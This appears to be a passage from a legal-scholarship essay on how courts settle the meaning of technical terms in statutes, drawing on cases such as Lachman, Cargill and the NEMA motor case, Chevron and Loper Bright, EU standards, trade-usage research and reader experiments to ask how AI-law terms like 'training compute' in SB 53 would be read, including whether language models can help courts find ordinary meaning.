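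The majority also did not adopt all of the technical vocabulary. In a footnote, it left open whether only technical barriers, such as passwords, count as limits on access, or whether contracts and policies count too. One of the computing dictionaries that Barrett cited defines "authorization" as a process by which users gain or are denied access after the system has checked who they are. If she had adopted that definition, she would probably have decided that only technical barriers count.

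Justice Thomas, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Alito, asked how an ordinary reader would describe a man who used a database when his employer had expressly forbidden it. He accepted that "so" referred to obtaining information by computer, and based his argument on the word "entitled". On his reading, people are entitled to do something only when the proper grounds exist. A valet, for example, may take a customer's car to park it, but not for a joyride. He added that property law treats permission to enter land the same way. Thomas argued that when a definition has two possible readings, the ordinary meaning of the defined phrase should decide between them.

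Thomas also thought the majority's reading had odd results. An employee would commit a crime by playing solitaire if his employer had closed the games folder to him, but a scientist allowed to open weapons blueprints for his work could take them to help a hostile state without exceeding his access. Barrett replied that Thomas's examples of entitlement all left out the word "so".

Thomas's answer on "access" was that, whatever the word means, "entitled" still depends on the circumstances. That point matters most for other technical laws, because proof that one word in a phrase has a specialist sense doesn't show that the words around it do. Engineers could agree completely about what a floating-point operation is without settling what "trained using" means in SB 53.

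### Where specialist evidence did not settle the word

In the First Circuit's *United States v. Lachman* (2004), exporters argued that their industry understood "specially designed" more narrowly than the government did. The 1988 export rules required a licence for hot isostatic presses with chambers at least 5 inches across, and for controls "specially designed" for such presses. These machines compress material evenly from all sides and can make it suitable for missile parts.

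The defendants had agreed to sell India an 18-inch press, then changed the contract to a 4.9-inch press, which needed no licence. The same day, the company's president signed a letter promising that the control panel would have spare capacity for a larger vessel. The defendants' engineers later connected the panel to a larger press from Switzerland. The defendants said that "specially designed" meant designed only for a restricted press, while the government said that the term included a panel designed to run both sizes.

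The exporters offered affidavits from former officials and people in the export business, who said the phrase meant exclusive use. They also had accounts of officials saying so at industry seminars, and minutes from a 1975 meeting of COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls. At that meeting, the American delegation said the phrase meant equipment "used solely for a particular purpose". In a later appeal, *US v. Walter Lachman* (2008), the court called a note from the meeting perhaps the defendants' strongest evidence.

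The First Circuit agreed that a true term of art should have its industry meaning, but found that "specially designed" had not been shown to be one. It said the affidavits described a common legal interpretation of the rule rather than a technical meaning in an industry. The judges therefore never had to weigh industry understanding against the ordinary meaning. They disregarded the minutes and the officials' private views because exporters at large could not have read them, and the seminar remarks because they were too informal.

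General dictionaries supported both readings, so the court relied on the regulation's purpose. If the term covered only products designed exclusively for a controlled use, an exporter could escape control by adding a permitted use to a dangerous product. The court also rejected a vagueness challenge, partly because the exporters could have asked the Commerce Department for an opinion, although the department had not yet published a general definition. Exporters can now consult the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed Decision Tool Glossary*.

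Technical usage is hard to separate from legal interpretation in a heavily regulated trade. "Specially designed" appeared more than 100 times on the 1988 control list, and many exporters may have had no use for the term outside that list. The distinction still poses a risk for AI companies. If their compliance officers all believe that abandoned runs don't count towards 10^26 operations, a court could treat that belief as a shared legal opinion rather than technical usage. The court would find it harder to dismiss engineers' use of "training run" in their own papers.

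In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice refused to define "scientific research" by scientists' standards. A 1946 convention allows states to permit the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan had authorized a programme that aimed to kill about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year. Australia relied on the ecologist Marc Mangel, who said that research needs clear and achievable objectives, appropriate methods, peer review and care to avoid harming the stocks. The judges replied that these criteria largely reflected one expert's view of well-conceived research and were not an interpretation of the convention. They did not define the term themselves, and they accepted that the programme could broadly be called scientific research.

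Japan lost anyway, by twelve votes to four. To decide whether the killing was "for purposes of" research, the judges asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. Expert evidence helped show that Japan had weak reasons for its sample sizes and had done little to study non-lethal methods. Over seven seasons the whalers took 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, yet Japan did not revise the programme's aims or targets to match. A court might treat an AI evaluator's testimony the same way. It could refuse to treat good evaluation practice as the legal meaning of "assessment", but still rely on the evaluator to judge whether a company's tests could have found what the company said it was looking for.

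In the Supreme Court case *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the two sides agreed on how a bump stock works but disagreed on whether the legal definition of a machine gun covers a rifle fitted with one. A 1934 law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "automatically" and "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock lets a semi-automatic rifle slide back and forth against the shooter's shoulder. Recoil drives the rifle back, the shooter's non-trigger hand pushes it forward, and the trigger keeps bumping into a finger that stays still. A "function of the trigger" could mean a movement of the trigger itself, which each shot requires, or the shooter's initial pull, which is enough for many shots.

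Thomas, now writing for a majority of six, took the mechanical view. He used general dictionaries to define a thing's function as its mode of action. He relied on gunsmithing manuals, and on diagrams from the brief of a group supporting the challenge, to show that the trigger must reset after every shot. He added that the weapon did not fire "automatically" either, because the shooter has to keep pushing forward. In passages of her dissent that Thomas quotes, Justice Sotomayor accused the majority of using "technical arguments" to resist the phrase's ordinary meaning.

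*Cargill* is hard to classify as a win or a loss for specialist meaning. Thomas took the meaning of "function of the trigger" from general dictionaries, citing no gunsmith's definition, and used the manuals to establish the facts. The federal firearms bureau, which has its own specialists, had decided more than ten times that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. It reversed its position after a gunman using bump stocks killed 58 people in Las Vegas in 2017.

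Close study of the trigger assembly cannot show that Congress cared more about the trigger's movement than the shooter's, though it makes the mechanical view look natural. Thomas's better argument for that view was that a skilled shooter can bump fire an unmodified rifle. The government's reasoning would therefore make ordinary semi-automatic rifles machine guns too, which nobody accepted.

The decision also gave the law's purpose much less weight than *Lachman* had. Thomas answered the complaint about evasion by noting that the law still covered every traditional machine gun. Alito thought the Congress that passed the law would have seen no material difference between the weapons, but he considered the text clear. An AI developer that splits one training process into parts to stay below a compute threshold might win under this reasoning but lose under the First Circuit's.

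### Choosing among rival specialists

These courts looked for the group whose use of the word was connected to what the law did. None of them counted how many specialists took each side or ranked their credentials. The duty laws classed imported goods by the names used in trade, so Story asked what the market called the tea. Congress had borrowed "working conditions" from job evaluators, so Marshall read it as they did. Barrett adopted the computing sense of "access" on the ground that the statute was about computers. That reason is weaker, because the statute also protects property, and Thomas could point to property lawyers as another group with a settled way of thinking about permission.

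AI terms will produce conflicts of this kind within a single company. Staff who manage a computing cluster may record every job a model team ran as "training" so that they can bill the team for it, while researchers writing up the model may report only the final run. Story's approach would be to ask what each record was for. SB 53 uses operations as a proxy for capability, so the researchers' record fits the law's purpose better than the billing record does, provided it includes the operations spent generating practice problems.

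### Proving a usage

The most persuasive evidence came from people who were not thinking about a lawsuit when they produced it. Buyers in New York paid the bohea price because they thought they were buying bohea, and Corning scored its jobs to set wages. The affidavits in *Lachman*, by contrast, came from people recalling for a criminal case what a phrase had meant years earlier. Witnesses from a trade can still help, but *Nix* shows that the value of their testimony depends heavily on the question they are asked. Asking whether a word has a special meaning invites a yes or no. It would be more useful to show engineers a list of computing jobs and ask which ones they would include in a published total.

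Whether a usage was public also matters, though not equally for both sides. The exporters could not rely on COCOM minutes that the government had kept classified, while the government could use Corning's internal job plans against Corning. This difference is reasonable because a company can fairly be held to its own usage but can't expect the public to know a meaning that only insiders have seen. Marshall also had Corning's public testimony to Congress, which showed that the plans reflected a usage common in industry.

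Dictionaries are the easiest evidence to find but often the least informative. They can show that a technical sense exists, as they did for "access", but not that the legislature chose it. They also lag behind new fields, so a judge may find no entry for "training compute". The drafting record can supply what dictionaries lack if it shows where a phrase came from.

The strongest evidence for a developer arguing that abandoned runs fall outside SB 53 would be technical reports from several laboratories, published before September 2025, that define their compute totals and exclude such runs. The Attorney General's lawyers would first search the developer's own earlier reports for one that counted abandoned runs.

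## Who may state what specialists mean: agencies, standards bodies and industry groups

Judges hear what AI engineers mean by "training compute" from intermediaries, such as an agency explaining its rule or a trade association filing a brief, because they can't poll the engineers themselves. Most of these intermediaries have something to gain from the answer. Some also have legal powers, so their reading can matter even if engineers don't share it.

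| Body | Source of expertise | Legal force of its reading | Stake in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agency | Its own specialists and public comments | Persuasive, unless Congress has delegated the definition | The reach of its own powers |
| European Commission | Its AI Office and outside experts | Guidelines don't bind courts | It enforces the rules it explains |
| Drafters of the EU code of practice | Independent experts, with comments from developers and others | Signatories can use the code to show compliance | Mixed |
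| European standards bodies | Committees that include company engineers | Meeting a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance | Many members' employers must comply |
| Industry association | Direct access to practitioners | None of its own | Its members bear the duties |

### Chevron and the small electric motor

For forty years, US federal courts gave agencies an advantage in disputes over technical words. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, a court first asked whether Congress had clearly settled the question. If the law was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if the judges preferred another. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. United States Department of Energy* (2011), the Fourth Circuit applied this rule against the trade body that had written the disputed vocabulary.

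Congress had told the department to set efficiency standards for small electric motors. Congress defined these as "NEMA general purpose" motors of a certain electrical type, "built in a two-digit frame number series in accordance with" MG1, a 1987 standard from NEMA, the manufacturers' association. In 2010 the department issued a rule for motors of up to 3 horsepower. NEMA objected that MG1's tables class a motor as small only up to 1 horsepower, or less for some designs, and as medium above that.

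The department replied that the reference to MG1 fixed only the frame, meaning the motor's physical size. The frame number is the height of the shaft above the motor's feet, in inches, multiplied by 16. A fairly powerful motor can fit in a small frame.

The department won by two votes to one. Judge King found nothing in the definition that clearly incorporated the horsepower tables. Congress had mentioned MG1 only alongside the frame number, and elsewhere in the same law it had expressly set a horsepower range. He found the department's reading reasonable because it matched what manufacturers did. Their catalogues advertised motors of up to 3 horsepower in two-digit frames as "general purpose". When NEMA surveyed its members about shipments of such motors, they included ones above the limits NEMA was now defending.

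In a footnote, the majority refused to give special weight to the "self-interested constructs advanced by regulated parties", even when those parties had drafted the words. NEMA lost partly because its own members' everyday usage conflicted with its official position. An association's official position and its members' practice are separate pieces of evidence.

Judge Shedd, dissenting, thought Congress had adopted the whole of MG1 and that NEMA's considered view of its own publication deserved attention. He was not persuaded by the catalogues, because he wanted to know what Congress and NEMA had understood "small motor" to mean in 1992. A House committee report from that year described the motors as "of less than one horsepower". He also accused the department of changing its position, since it had earlier agreed that MG1 applied to "all facets" of the definition. He distrusted its motives,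 quoting an earlier decision's remark that agencies tend "to swell, not shrink".

Trade groups sometimes won under *Chevron* too. Fireplace and propane associations challenged the same department's attempt to treat decorative fireplaces as "direct heating equipment", and the D.C. Circuit (2013) rejected that attempt. The court owed the department's reading no deference because it found that the reading conflicted with the statute.

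### Loper Bright and the motor case today

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which directs courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". When a statute is ambiguous, judges must now choose the reading they think best rather than defer to the agency's.

Courts may still learn from the agency. Roberts kept the approach of *Skidmore*, a 1944 decision under which the weight of an agency's view depends on its thoroughness, reasoning and consistency. He added that a view is especially useful if the agency formed it around the time of enactment and has kept it since. The 1946 Act still requires courts to review an agency's factual findings and policy choices deferentially. If a federal agency found that a training run used 9 × 10^25 operations, a court would not normally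 recount them, but it would decide for itself whether runs that the developer abandoned also count under the law.

NEMA would have a better chance today, though the department could still win. The department's view would get only modest weight under *Skidmore*. It had studied the market carefully, but it first took up the question in 2006, fourteen years after enactment, and a 2007 document described MG1's small motors as stopping at 1 horsepower. The catalogues would also help the department less. Under *Chevron* they showed that it had made a sensible policy choice. Now they would be evidence of what the words mean, and NEMA could object that they came years too late. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) describes a Supreme Court that has since used *Loper Bright* to stress independent review and the original public meaning of statutes, which would support that objection.

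The department's best argument would come from MG1, whose definition of a small machine covers any machine built in a two-digit frame, regardless of horsepower. Judge King's points about the sentence's structure also still hold, because they never depended on deference. However, MG1 requires general-purpose motors to have standard ratings, and the department admitted that MG1 gives none for small motors above 1 horsepower. A judge could reasonably rule either way, and *Chevron* deference used to decide such cases.

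### Kagan's warning and the power to delegate

Justice Elena Kagan used AI as an example of what courts would get wrong without *Chevron*. At oral argument in January 2024, Roll Call reported, she said Congress "can hardly see a week in the future" on such subjects and may prefer agencies to answer the hard questions. In her dissent that June, quoted by The New Republic, she asked, "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" She expected courts to take a commanding role in answering that question.

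Roberts replied for the majority, in a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, that some statutes "expressly delegate" to an agency the authority to give a term its meaning. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) gives the example of a pesticide law under which a "pest" includes any organism the agency's head declares to be one. Congress could similarly define a frontier model as any model in a class the Department of Commerce designates. A court would then ask whether the department had stayed within its authority, and engineers' usage would matter much less.

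Policymakers have already tried letting agencies set part of a technical definition. Executive Order 14110 directed the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions for the models it covered. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set the compute thresholds from 2027. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that the agency could have changed the thresholds but not the rest of the definition.

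Because of that limit, express delegation only partly answers Kagan. It works for words that legislators know they can't define precisely. But authority to change 10^26 to 10^27 doesn't obviously include authority to decide whether "trained using" covers abandoned runs, and legislators can't expressly delegate power over an ambiguity they haven't noticed. *Chevron* left those overlooked ambiguities to agencies as well.

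Delegation can also be slow. Van Arsdale and Frazier report that agencies estimate making a rule takes six months to more than four years, and that the Food and Drug Administration's internal average is three and a half years. Congress can shorten the procedure, but a court might still strike down a definition if it thought the agency was claiming power over a matter of great economic or political significance without clear authority from Congress.

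Congress can delegate the definition of a term to a private standards body. A federal regulation that adopts a technical standard has to name the version, but a statute can adopt future versions in advance. US law does this for "drug", which it defines partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a published compendium of medicines.

The motor law more cautiously named the 1987 edition of MG1. Later editions classified motors with closed housings as general purpose, and the environmental group Earthjustice wanted the department to regulate those too. The department declined because it relied on the 1987 definition. Fixing the edition stops an industry from rewriting the law through its own standard, but ties the law to old technology. An AI statute that adopted a named 2026 standard on measuring compute would have the same problem, probably much sooner.

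*Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute, so it doesn't bind state courts applying SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law. California's approach resembles *Skidmore*. The state's Supreme Court held in *Yamaha* (1998) that courts judge a statute's meaning independently and give an agency's interpretation whatever weight the circumstances justify. Courts may give little weight to a reading of SB 53 that the Attorney General first announces in a lawsuit.

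New York's highest court set a different test in *Kurcsics* (1980). Its judges defer to an agency when a question requires an understanding of operational practices, but not when it is one of "pure statutory reading". The office that implements the RAISE Act could argue that whether to count abandoned runs depends on how laboratories operate, while a developer would answer that "trained using" is ordinary statutory language. The developer seems to have the stronger argument, unless the office can show that its answer depends on something it learned from inspecting how laboratories work.

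### Guidelines, codes and standards in the EU

The EU's legislators let the Commission amend the AI Act's compute threshold and add benchmarks as technology changes, through delegated acts that have the force of law. The Commission's guidelines do not have that force. In July 2025 it published guidelines on general-purpose models, including its rules for counting training compute, and acknowledged in them that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

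The guidelines still have practical force, because the Commission enforces the rules for these models. The Court held in *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005) that when the Commission publishes rules for its own conduct, it can't depart from them in a particular case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. A developer would have a good defence if the Commission fined it for following the guidelines. It would have no such protection if a court later ruled that the Commission had misread the Act.

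The code of practice for general-purpose models, also from July 2025, is a set of voluntary commitments. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, and developers, academics and civil society groups commented on successive versions. Under the Act, providers can rely on an approved code to show that they meet their obligations until a harmonised standard is available. A provider that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other adequate means. The code's wording was thus negotiated and has a legal use, and a court could consult it without treating it as a record of how engineers speak.

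A harmonised standard carries more weight. European standards bodies draft it at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*, a company that complies with the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The Commission's original request for AI standards, in 2023, concerned high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models.

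A company's expert who helps draft a harmonised standard can explain what the committee intended, but can't decide what the standard means. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder sued the supplier of crushed stone that had damaged a youth centre in Dublin, and the dispute depended partly on the harmonised standard for the stone. The Court of Justice held that the standard was part of EU law, although a private body had written it, and that the Court could therefore interpret it.

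A dispute over the AI Act can reach the EU's courts when a national judge refers a question or when a provider challenges a Commission decision. The Act lets the Court cancel, reduce or increase a fine. EU judges decide questions of law afresh, but they have traditionally been more restrained in reviewing complex technical assessments. In the *Microsoft* competition case of 2007, the EU's lower court said it would in principle check such assessments only for manifest error. A provider that disputes the meaning of "computation used for its training" should therefore get a fuller review than one that disputes how the Commission scored its model on a benchmark.

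### What happened when trades wrote down their customs

A standards committee or trade association may not simply record what its members already mean. Lisa Bernstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, investigated this through archival research for a critique of the Uniform Commercial Code, the US model law on sales, under which courts read merchants' contracts in the light of trade usage. *The Myth Of Trade Usages* (Bernstein, 2018) summarises the work, which she first published in 1999.

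She chose four trades from the early twentieth century: hay, grain and feed, textiles, and silk. Merchants in these trades repeatedly made similar deals with one another over long periods, so common usage was most likely to develop there. Their associations ran private arbitration and wanted written rules for the arbitrators. If the merchants already shared the same customs, writing them down should have been quick.

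Most of the trades took years to agree on written rules. Hay merchants couldn't agree on what a "bale" was, or even whether size or weight defined it. When one proposed that dealers should request certain freight charges within a "reasonable time", colleagues ridiculed the phrase, and the more definite limits that members suggested ranged from ten days after payment of the freight bills to nine months. New York's textile merchants had worked within the same three blocks for over thirty years, but took another eighteen to produce a 39-page rulebook. The committees ended up working rather like legislatures, treating claims about existing custom as one consideration among dozens.

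*In Defense of the Incorporation Strategy* (Kraus and Walt, 1999) replied that this evidence proves less than it seems to. A national committee may quarrel because each region has its own clear custom, and a court can apply that custom when both parties come from the same region. An imprecise custom can also settle many disputes. Hay dealers disagreed about whether a "carload" meant ten tons or twelve, but eight tons would be too little under either meaning. Kraus and Walt also thought that trades just starting to serve a national market were poor evidence about later ones.

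Their argument about imprecision carries over well to compute. If laboratories' different counting methods give totals between 1.3 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^26 for the same model, the model is above California's threshold on every method, and a court needn't choose between them. Usage fails to settle the question only when the threshold falls within the range. The argument about local custom carries over less well, since a rule for all developers can't easily give "training" one meaning at one company and another at its competitor.

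A later survey weakens the objection that the evidence is old. In the late 1990s researchers questioned grain and feed traders around Amarillo, Texas. Of these, 72 per cent said there were unwritten practices they expected their partners to follow, but none of them could give an example until the interviewers probed further. The traders also disagreed about what the letters in "FOB", a standard delivery term, stood for: 32 per cent said "fee on board" instead of "free on board". The missing examples are stronger evidence than the confusion over FOB, because traders who forget what an abbreviation stands for may still understand the term in practice.

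Kraus and Walt expected parties to prove usage with expert witnesses and statistics. Bernstein (2015), in *Custom in the Courts*, checked this against 173 sales disputes decided between 1970 and 2007, and obtained a significant part of the litigation record for 63 of them. Expert testimony appeared in at most 31.5 per cent of cases, and nobody offered statistics showing how regularly traders followed a practice. Among cases where a trial court found that a usage existed, just over half rested only on testimony from the parties or their employees. In one dispute over a used combine harvester, a dealer's experienced employee said nothing about the trade's practice except "no" when asked whether it was customary to give a warranty.

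These are reported cases, which may differ from those that settled or left no published opinion. Bernstein acknowledges that her findings don't strictly prove that trade usages don't exist, but they do show how little evidence courts have been willing to accept. She also found that grain and cotton merchants arbitrating disputes in their own trades refused to use unwritten custom to interpret a contract's terms. They considered custom only where neither the contract nor the written trade rules covered the issue.

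### The Frontier Model Forum as a witness

The nearest equivalent to NEMA in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes issue briefs and technical reports on subjects such as measuring training compute, assessing dangerous capabilities and writing safety frameworks. Its members have trained many of the most capable models, so few organisations are better placed to know how laboratories use these terms.

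The Forum doesn't speak for practitioners in general. Its six member companies are all American, and a position they share gives a court little evidence of usage at Mistral in Paris, at Chinese developers, or among university researchers and independent evaluators. Most importantly, its members are the companies that the compute thresholds are meant to cover. The Forum published its brief on measuring training compute in 2024, before SB 53 but after Executive Order 14110 had attached reporting duties to 10^26 operations, so its members already had a stake in how training compute was counted.

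The Forum's documents still have some value, and the motor case suggests how to use them. The Department of Energy compared NEMA's position with its members' catalogues and shipment figures. A court could compare a Forum definition with the technical reports that Forum members wrote for other researchers, and with what those members told investors about the size of their training runs. Agreement would be good evidence that practitioners actually use the term that way. If the definition turned out narrower than the usage in the members' own reports, the court should rely on the reports.

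Bernstein's committees suggest also checking how the group reached its wording. Drafts and minutes would show whether the companies recorded a definition they already used or bargained for a new one. A bargained definition may be sensible, and a legislature could adopt it, but it is not evidence of what engineers meant before the bargain. The Forum's statement would be the strongest evidence where it went against its members' interests, for example if it told developers to include abandoned runs in their totals.

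## Experiments on how readers understand technical words in laws

Courts can also get evidence of meaning by asking readers directly, without going through an agency or a trade group. At the 2020 hearing of *Facebook v. Duguid*, a case about automatic telephone diallers, Chief Justice Roberts suggested that the most useful way to find the natural meaning of a statute was probably to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. Legal scholars have run much larger polls. Their experiments tested legal terms and everyday words rather than phrases like "frontier model" or "training compute", so applying the results to AI laws requires a further inference.

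### Whom general readers defer to

Judges who favour ordinary meaning often say that the public understands laws this way. Tobia and colleagues tested that claim in five studies with 4,365 participants in total and found that people regularly take words in a law to have technical legal meanings.

The first study found that people generally think legal experts know more than they do about what legal terms mean and would accept an expert's interpretation. The second found that people also defer to experts on technical meanings. The third found that a person can use a word competently and still leave its exact limits to experts.

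The fourth study dealt most directly with the courts' presumption of ordinary meaning. Tobia and colleagues report that people's understanding of a word depended on whether it appeared in a law and whether it was an ordinary or legal term. Even words with a familiar everyday meaning could take on a legal one. *Progressive Textualism* (Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, 2022) gives "intent" and "tribunal" as examples of words that people assumed had technical legal meanings when they appeared in law.

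The fifth study examined how people find out what a law means. Most Americans had never had a lawyer's help understanding a legal text, though most would have sought it if it were free. Most had looked up a law themselves, and the great majority of those had used sources such as Google. These findings weaken Justice Barrett's argument that judges may read a statute as a lawyer would because the public relies on lawyers to explain the law. A reader who searches for an AI term online may well find a developer's own explanation.

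These results are strongest for legal terms of art. They support reading "material modification" in SB 53 as a lawyer would, but they are much weaker evidence about how to read "floating-point operation". Tobia and colleagues say that people defer to scientists about scientific words such as "elm", but they cite the philosophical literature on the division of linguistic labour for this rather than an experiment. They also describe the research as early-stage and make their proposals conditional on replication.

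The studies also don't show which experts general readers would defer to on an AI term. A Californian who reads "trained" in SB 53 may suspect that the word has a special meaning but expect a lawyer, rather than an engineer, to explain it. If so, the public's deference would support the word's legal meaning over the one engineers use.

Even if the public did defer to engineers, that would not show that engineers agree with one another. People can reasonably assume that there is one correct way to count training compute and that specialists know it, even when specialists use several. Surveys of AI researchers are better evidence of whether specialists agree, because their respondents are specialists.

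Chin (2017) collected definitions of the same terms from lawyers and scientists and found that the two groups disagreed about some of them. A machine-learning program could reliably classify the definitions by the writer's profession. This suggests that a drafter can hear a word from a scientist and write it into a bill with a different meaning in mind. But people can define a word differently and still apply it to the same things. For example, an engineer and a legislative lawyer might define "training" in quite different language but count the same runs as training.

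### How much readers agree about "plain" text

In *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Martínez (2025) tested how far readers agree when a judge has called a text plain. He used 180 real disputes over the wording of statutes, contracts and other legal documents. In each, the judge had claimed to follow the plain meaning and had favored one interpretive tool, such as a dictionary or a rule of grammar, over another. He preregistered his main analyses and recruited 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 non-lawyers.

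Each participant read eight short provisions and answered a yes-or-no question about each. One provision, from a Virginia case, made it unlawful to let "any horse, mule, cattle, hog, sheep, or goat" run loose on enclosed land, and participants had to say whether it covered a turkey. They also gave their confidence in each answer and estimated how many other people would agree with them.

| Measure | Non-lawyers | Lawyers |
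|---|---|---|
| Average share choosing the more popular answer | 74.7% | 77.3% |
| Disputes in which at least two-thirds agreed | 127 of 180 | 132 of 180 |
| Disputes in which the majority agreed with the judge | 139 of 180 | 143 of 180 |
| Average confidence in one's own answer | 86.5% | 89.4% |

With only two possible answers, the more popular one always gets at least half the votes, so an average of about 75 per cent is halfway between an even split and unanimity. Readers agreed more than they would have by guessing, but a judge who calls a text plain can still expect about one reader in four to disagree. Readers who chose the less popular answer also tended to be highly confident, so a reader's confidence is poor evidence that others read the text the same way.

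Lawyers and non-lawyers had the same majority answer in 146 of the 180 disputes, but specialist and ordinary meaning may differ more often than this suggests. Martínez left out disputes that needed a lot of background knowledge, such as complicated bankruptcy and tax cases, and he expects that the two groups might differ more on technical texts. He could easily have excluded a dispute over training compute for the same reason. His specialists were also all lawyers, and an engineer who has spent years logging training runs may read "trained using" differently from both groups.

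Lawyers correctly predicted the non-lawyers' majority answer only 56 per cent of the time, because they expected the two groups' answers to differ more than they did. So a judge or company lawyer who says how the public would understand "High capability" in a safety framework needs better evidence than intuition.

The study is more directly useful for interpreting the grammar of AI laws, which can decide a case regardless of what engineers mean by their terms. *Duguid*, one of the 180 disputes, depended largely on which verbs a phrase about number generators modified. The "shall include" list in SB 53's compute count raises a similar problem. A provision in the study, from a federal sentencing case, had much the same structure as that list. It said that prior sentences count, "including" misdemeanour sentences without imprisonment, and participants had to decide whether misdemeanour sentences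 with imprisonment count too.

The court in that case had treated the named item as an example and counted the others too. Across the ten disputes in which courts reasoned this way, an average of more than half of readers agreed with them. Where courts had instead treated a list as complete, as with the farm animals, about 82 per cent of non-lawyers and 84 per cent of lawyers agreed. Readers can evidently tell the two kinds of list apart. SB 53's "shall include" looks more like the sentencing rule than the list of animals, which weakens any argument that abandoned runs are excluded just because the list doesn't mention them.

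SB 53's list ends with "other material modifications". A developer that uses a large amount of compute to compress a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware could argue that this phrase covers only changes similar to the listed ones, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The argument relies on a rule lawyers call *ejusdem generis*. When judges in the sample relied on it, only 38.7 per cent of non-lawyers and 44.8 per cent of lawyers agreed with the result. But Martínez also notes an earlier experiment in which people read "gin, bourbon, vodka, tequila, rum, and other beverages" as excluding orange juice. People do apply the rule when the listed items have something obvious in common, so the developer would have to show that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do.

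### Dictionaries and usage databases

Judges often look words up in dictionaries. Some now also search a corpus, a large database of texts, to see how often writers use a word in a given sense and which words tend to appear near it. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) ran four experiments comparing both methods with people's judgements about what a word covers. One used expert judges, and another repeated the test across ten examples. Neither method reliably matched people's judgements, and the two often gave very different results.

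Tobia's main example is "vehicle". One dictionary defines it as "a means of carrying or transporting something", which could include roller skates or a baby carrier, though people generally don't call these vehicles. In a database search, "vehicle" appears mostly near words such as "motor" and "electric", which suggests cars. "Aeroplane" doesn't usually appear near it, but that doesn't mean an aeroplane is not a vehicle. Writers seldom call an aeroplane a vehicle because they have a more exact word for it. Tobia calls the mistake of inferring otherwise the Nonappearance Fallacy.

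The fallacy is a serious risk with AI terms. A search of research papers might find "training compute" often used with figures for final runs and almost never with figures for abandoned runs. This could mean that engineers exclude abandoned runs from the term, or only that researchers seldom write about their failures.

Tobia also found that dictionary definitions tend to lead readers to interpret terms broadly, while usage data leads them to typical cases. In a dispute over a compute threshold, a dictionary would therefore usually help the regulator, and usage data would usually help the developer. A judge who is shown only one of these sources should ask why that party chose it.

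Lee and Mouritsen, the leading advocates of corpus searches in law, replied that surveys give no special access to people's knowledge of their language. They also objected that the experiments ignored the grammar and context around a word, and that their method had done poorly because the database test was badly designed. The point about context has some merit, since someone asked whether a skateboard is a vehicle may answer differently after reading a rule about noise in parks. But a judge who counts how often a word appears across thousands of unrelated articles has the same problem.

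In the 20 dictionary disputes that Martínez studied, most readers on average agreed with the judge. This may not contradict the earlier experiments, because those judges had read the whole provision and could choose among definitions. They may have settled on a sensible reading before finding a dictionary to support it. Martínez acknowledges that his data can't show which came first.

### Language models as witnesses

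In 2024 Judge Kevin Newsom, of the federal appeals court in Atlanta, suggested that courts might consult large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to help find the ordinary meaning of words. He made the suggestion in a separate opinion in *Snell*, a case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy, after asking chatbots about the word. Later that year, in *Deleon*, the court considered whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" him. Newsom put the phrase to three models ten times each. The answers differed slightly in wording but shared a common core, and he thought this resembled the variation among human speakers. He concluded that models could play a "valuable auxiliary role".

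Thirty answers from chatbots are not equivalent to thirty people's answers, because a model's answers vary less. Martínez asked a model each of his 180 questions 100 times at each of nine randomness settings. Even at the most random setting, it gave the same answer more than 95 per cent of the time on average, while about a quarter of human readers typically disagreed with the majority. Asking a model to estimate the percentage of readers who would say yes roughly halved the error.

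Martínez quotes several critics from 2025 whose objections go beyond the repeated questions. Jonathan Choi warned that small technical choices can greatly change a model's answer, and that the further training that makes a model a useful assistant also moves it away from how people use words. Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert concluded that judges can't learn a term's ordinary meaning from current AI tools. A team led by Brandon Waldon advised judges not to rely on asking chatbots directly about legal texts.

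GPT-4 agreed with the majority of non-lawyers in 140 of the 180 disputes, and the judges did so in 139. GPT-4 could seldom name the case behind a question, so it probably wasn't just recalling the court's decision. These results are enough to show that models can track ordinary meaning to some extent. Much stronger models have appeared since the study, but in this sample newer models did not do clearly better than older ones. GPT-4 disagreed with the majority in the other 40 disputes, and a judge wouldn't know in advance whether the case at hand was one of them. A lawyer could also try different wordings of a question until the model gave a helpful answer, and show the court only that answer.

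The evidence that models can separate specialist from general usage is weaker, and none of the tests involved engineers. The best model predicted the non-lawyers' majority answer in 73.7 per cent of trials, far more often than lawyers did. The best model predicted the lawyers' majority answer in 70.4 per cent of trials, compared with 73 per cent for lawyers. A model may therefore be a useful check on a lawyer's guess about how the public reads a term, but lawyers are still better at judging how other lawyers read it.

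AI terms create further difficulties. A language model learns from a mix of research papers, news reports, statutes and law firms' summaries. If a judge asks it what "frontier model" means, it may repeat the definition in SB 53, which doesn't show how practitioners used the phrase before legislators adopted it. A court that asked ChatGPT whether abandoned runs count as training would also be consulting the product of a company with a stake in the answer. This would be a problem even if OpenAI didn't interfere, because the other side couldn't check how the model's training had shaped its reply.

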